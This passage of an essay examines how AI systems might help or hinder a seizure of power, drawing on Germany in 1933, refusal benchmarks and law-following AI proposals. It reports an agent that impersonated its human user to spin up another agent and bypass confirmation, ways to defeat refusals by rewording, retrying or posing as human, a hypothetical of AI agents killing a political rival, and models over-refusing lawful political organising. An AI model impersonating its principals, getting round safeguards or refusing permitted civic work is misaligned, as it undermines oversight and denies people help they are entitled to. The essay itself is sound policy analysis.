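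These figures need some caution. The post gives Llama 4 Maverick 0% overall but also says it refused every direct request, which cannot both be true. Hall's scenarios all have an authoritarian purpose, so they cannot show how a model responds to harmless requests and do not support the post's conclusion that the top models have become too cautious to be useful. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, says that Anthropic now trains and evaluates its Claude models on the test. Claude's later scores may therefore partly reflect practice on similar scenarios, though using unpublished ones limits this effect.

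### Taking power from one person or from a society

Many requests that shift power do not sound authoritarian at all. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, wrote 576 of them, set in workplaces, markets, governments and elsewhere, and sent them to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. The requests stated a goal but no method, so a model could not object to the means. They fell into three types:

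| Type of request | Who gains power | Who loses it | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user | Nobody | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Nobody | Another party | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | The user | The party it is taken from | 23.6% |

The three types of request ranked in this order by refusal rate for all 24 models. The rate for power grabbing is six percentage points higher than the other two combined, so the models seem to react to something beyond one side's gain and the other's loss. But they refused power grabs only slightly more often than sensitive requests that shifted no power, such as one-sided arguments on divisive issues, which they refused 20.3% of the time.

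AI models refused to help with power grabs 13.8% of the time when the target was one person and 41.3% of the time when it was a whole society. Even when the target was a society, they helped more often than they refused. The higher refusal rate for larger targets helps against someone who openly asks for control of a country, but is less useful against a staged takeover. Hitler moved against the Communists, the state governments, the unions and the other parties in turn, and a system that responds mainly to the number of people losing power would be most likely to help with the early steps.

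When Martorell and colleagues rewrote the requests so that the user was an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, the odds that the models would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. An AI seeking power for itself might therefore get less help from other AI systems than a human leader would. However, the agents in the test identified themselves as AI, and an agent could avoid the extra refusals by posing as a human.

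One AI agent's refusal may achieve little if another agent can recruit a replacement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a small-scale example. An agent refused to post a code review because only another agent had told it to. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent, posed as the human user and told it not to ask for confirmation. A safeguard blocked the command. The user had wanted the review posted, and Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

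### When refusal helps the government

A high refusal rate can also hinder people who are resisting a takeover. In February 1933 the unions would have needed leaflets, meeting places and lists of contacts to organise a general strike. A model that refused to help with any political organising would have made this harder, while the government already had its police.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found a bias of this kind. They gave ten models requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only details such as whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when it took place in China. Refusals depended more on whether the activity involved organising people than on whether it supported or opposed the government, and the models often refused to help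 even with pro-government rallies. This resembles Chinese censorship, which earlier research found tolerates much criticism but suppresses attempts to organise.

Language affected how the models avoided helping. In Chinese they more often deflected a request than refused it outright, so counting only refusals would understate how often they avoided helping. The models that refused most were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request. Liu and colleagues estimated that Chinese models single out politics more than American ones do, but about a quarter of random regroupings of the models produced a gap at least as large, so the study did not establish a difference.

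Restrictions may also spread beyond the countries that impose them. *An Export We Don't Want*, from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models on requests for political criticism concerning ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests when the country punished criticism of the authorities and 14% when it did not, even though the requests were sent from Australia. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even deeply unjust rules or those of an illegitimate authority. In March 1933, such a model might have refused to help an SA man plan a raid, but also refused to help a Communist deputy avoid arrest.

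### From one request to eighteen months

PowerBench sent each model a single message, and even Hall's longest scenarios were conversations or short series of tasks. Neither test covers a sequence in which months pass, the law changes and a new minister gives the orders. If an AI system had refused to dismiss Jewish officials in March 1933 because no law allowed it, it would have had to decide again in April, when a law required it.

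Gradual pressure may also weaken a model's refusals. When 11 open-source models played the subject in a version of Milgram's obedience experiment, most reached or came close to the strongest electric shock before refusing. DystopiaBench, an open test whose maker is raising money on Manifund, leads models step by step toward harmful tasks, which is closer to the German pattern. PowerBench's refusal rates may also be too high for models in ordinary use, because it switched off the models' reasoning, and in a preliminary check of eight models, they refused less often with reasoning on.

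Refusals matter less if the leader can ask again. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of refusing each of nine steps, about the rate PowerBench found for power grabs against a society. A leader with only that system would get through all nine steps 1% of the time. With three such systems to try at each step, each refusing independently, the leader would succeed 55% of the time, and with five, 91%. Rewording a request could work much like trying another system.

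If a government relied on copies of a single model, they would tend to answer alike. This could be an advantage if the model reliably refused to help seize power, because all the copies would refuse. The Centre Party's deputies gave in partly because none of them could count on the others to vote no. The danger is that whoever controls the model could change an entire automated civil service with one update, whereas Hitler had to win over or frighten the officials he kept.

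Tests of public models provide little evidence about the danger from insiders with special access. Anthropic notes that versions without safeguards exist while a model is being developed, including one trained only to be helpful. Hall acknowledges that his test cannot show what someone inside a laboratory or government could do with such access. He has since written that a company's chief executive or a powerful official will always find a way around a model's guardrails.

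### Law-following AI in 1933

One proposed safeguard is to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its employer. Fear of prison or lawsuits can deter human officials from carrying out illegal orders, but it would not deter an AI system. In February 1933 Göring had to promise to protect policemen who used their guns, but AI henchmen would not have needed that promise.

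Current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so developers would not have to translate every statute into code. The agents would have to follow the most important laws, such as the constitution and the core of criminal law, but not necessarily every minor rule. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for this requirement is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they would test those agents before letting them exercise that power.

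The German case is a hard test of the idea. The table shows how a law-following system would probably have responded to eight orders if it had accepted the Enabling Act as valid.

| Order | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest Communists, 28 February 1933 | Obey | Hindenburg had signed a decree suspending personal liberty |
| Install a commissioner in Bavaria, 9 March | Uncertain | The decree required a failure to keep order, but the SA was causing the disorder |
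| Leave Communist deputies out of the quorum, 23 March | Refuse | They still held their seats |
| Dismiss Jewish officials, April | Obey | The Civil Service Law required it |
| Seize the union offices, 2 May | Refuse | No statute authorised the raids |
| Enforce the one-party law, July | Obey | The cabinet had passed it under the Enabling Act |
| Shoot Röhm and Schleicher, June and July 1934 | Refuse | The law excusing the killings came afterwards |
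| Put the merger of offices into effect, August 1934 | Refuse | The Enabling Act protected the president's powers |

A law-following system would have refused some of the worst orders, including the killings. *Law-Following AI* describes a similar scenario, in which a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. Instead of refusing, as law-following agents would, they hack the rival's campaign bus and drive it off a bridge.

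But several of these refusals would have changed little. The Enabling Act would have passed even if the Communist deputies had been able to vote. SA men raided the union offices, and SS men did most of the killing in 1934. Hitler tended to use officials when he had a law or decree to give them and party men when he did not, so an official who obeyed every law was often what he needed. Officials who refused to break the law would not have stopped others from breaking it. To protect the unions, AI police would have needed a duty to intervene and the force to do so.

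The most important question is whether the system would have accepted the Enabling Act as valid. If it had concluded that the state governments' assent was invalid because the Nazis had taken over those governments by force, it would have refused to apply any law based on the Act. That refusal would have had a far larger effect than any in the table, but it would also have meant rejecting an Act that most of the Reichstag had voted for and the president had signed.

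O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should settle such questions. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but they worry that agents acting on unorthodox readings could destabilise the legal order. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but some limits on the executive never come before a court. In Germany, predicting the courts might have made matters worse, since judges soon applied the fire decree far beyond its text. Or the executive could interpret the law for its own agents, which in March 1933 would have meant relying on Frick, the Nazi interior minister.

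The proposal is weakest under an unjust government. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer aligning AI to law rather than to a company's values because, in a republic, the law has more legitimacy than any other single source. That argument no longer applies once a government has abolished free elections. They list as an unsolved problem the risk that systems which rigorously follow an autocracy's laws could become tools of repression. They also accept that agents may need moral reasoning and that legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

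Legal alignment is broader than obedience to legal rules. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Noam Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems also borrow methods of legal interpretation and use legal concepts to organise trust and cooperation. They include only rules that come from legitimate institutions and processes. This qualification would help with the Civil Service Law, which was issued by a cabinet that had taken over parliament's powers. But someone would still have to decide when the institutions had lost their legitimacy, and Germans disagreed about that in 1933.

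### Developers' rules and elected governments

Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode participation in civic life, as Martorell and colleagues note. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, raises the same concern as Forethought about replacing soldiers and officials with AI. It says Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if Anthropic asks.

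Anthropic's constitution judges the legitimacy of a bid for power by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the person acts openly. It also warns that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power. A model applying these standards might have refused to help draft the Enabling Act because it removed parliament's control over legislation, whereas a model that only followed the law could have helped. The constitution's absolute prohibition covers only attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control. The decree of 4 February 1933, which let the authorities ban meetings and newspapers, would hardly have counted as such an attempt, so Claude would have had to rely on judgment rather than a firm rule.

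The obvious objection is that a private company would be overruling an elected government. During a dispute in early 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hall thinks both sides are partly right. A request to streamline content moderation could be ordinary administration or a step towards repression, and the model often cannot tell which. He wants models to recognise what they are helping to build, but would let laws, regulators and contracts determine how they respond.

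The German case makes the objection harder to dismiss, because the objection would have been strong at the time when a refusal could have done the most good. After the election of 5 March 1933, Hitler's coalition had a majority in the Reichstag and the president's support. A company that refused to help with the arrests would have been overruling a lawfully appointed government, and many Germans would have called that undemocratic.

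Companies can't be relied on to prevent a seizure of power either. The industrialists who financed the Nazis in February 1933 knew the government did not intend to hold another free election. An AI company might similarly put a government contract ahead of its own rules, or be unable to resist a government that threatened to take it over.

Parliament could better answer the objection by deciding in advance what government AI must refuse. A system that rejected an illegal order would then be carrying out parliament's decision, not the company's. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest voiding official actions taken by AI agents that have not passed a test of law-following. They also suggest chips that run only certified agents, which would make the rule harder for a minister to evade.

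Forethought recommends writing similar rules into contracts between AI companies and governments. It also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests, that the armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that no one person command enough of these systems to stage a coup. The last two measures would guard against the kind of concentrated force that Hitler's government inherited in the Prussian police. They would not have stopped the Enabling Act, because a large enough parliamentary majority can repeal safeguards.

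### The barriers of 1949

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, closed many of the routes Hitler had used. Parliament has since strengthened some of its protections.

| What happened in 1932–34 | Barrier in the Basic Law |
|---|---|
| The president chose chancellors who had no majority | Parliament elects the chancellor and can remove one only by electing a successor |
| Dissolution left Germany without a parliament | The old parliament stays in office until the new one meets |
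| A decree allowed unlimited detention | Police can hold someone without a judge's order only until the end of the next day |
| The cabinet outlawed other parties | Only the Constitutional Court can ban a party |
| An amendment let the cabinet ignore the constitution | Amendments must change the text and cannot abolish democracy or the states' role in legislation |

Amendments to the German constitution now need the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament, not just of those present, and two-thirds of the votes in the chamber that represents the states. The 444 votes for the Enabling Act would still have been enough, since two-thirds of 647 is 432. But either Catholic party could have defeated it alone, because it would have had only 372 votes without the Centre and 425 without the Bavarian People's Party. Arresting opponents would not have helped, because an absent member now counts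 the same as a no vote. Even a unanimous parliament could not have passed the Enabling Act lawfully, because the Basic Law protects democracy and the separation of powers from amendment.

The Basic Law requires any law that lets ministers issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power. Parliament could set the same limits for an AI system that decides tax cases or searches police records, and require a human judge to approve any detention the system recommends. These limits would rule out an open-ended grant of power like the Enabling Act, but they would work only if judges and officials could still check what the system was doing.

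The Prussian case of 1932 showed that constitutions do not enforce themselves. Since 1968 the Basic Law has given all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Only people hold that right, so a government that replaced its policemen with AI systems would remove officials who could use it. This would weaken the safeguard unless the law required the systems to refuse to help abolish that order.
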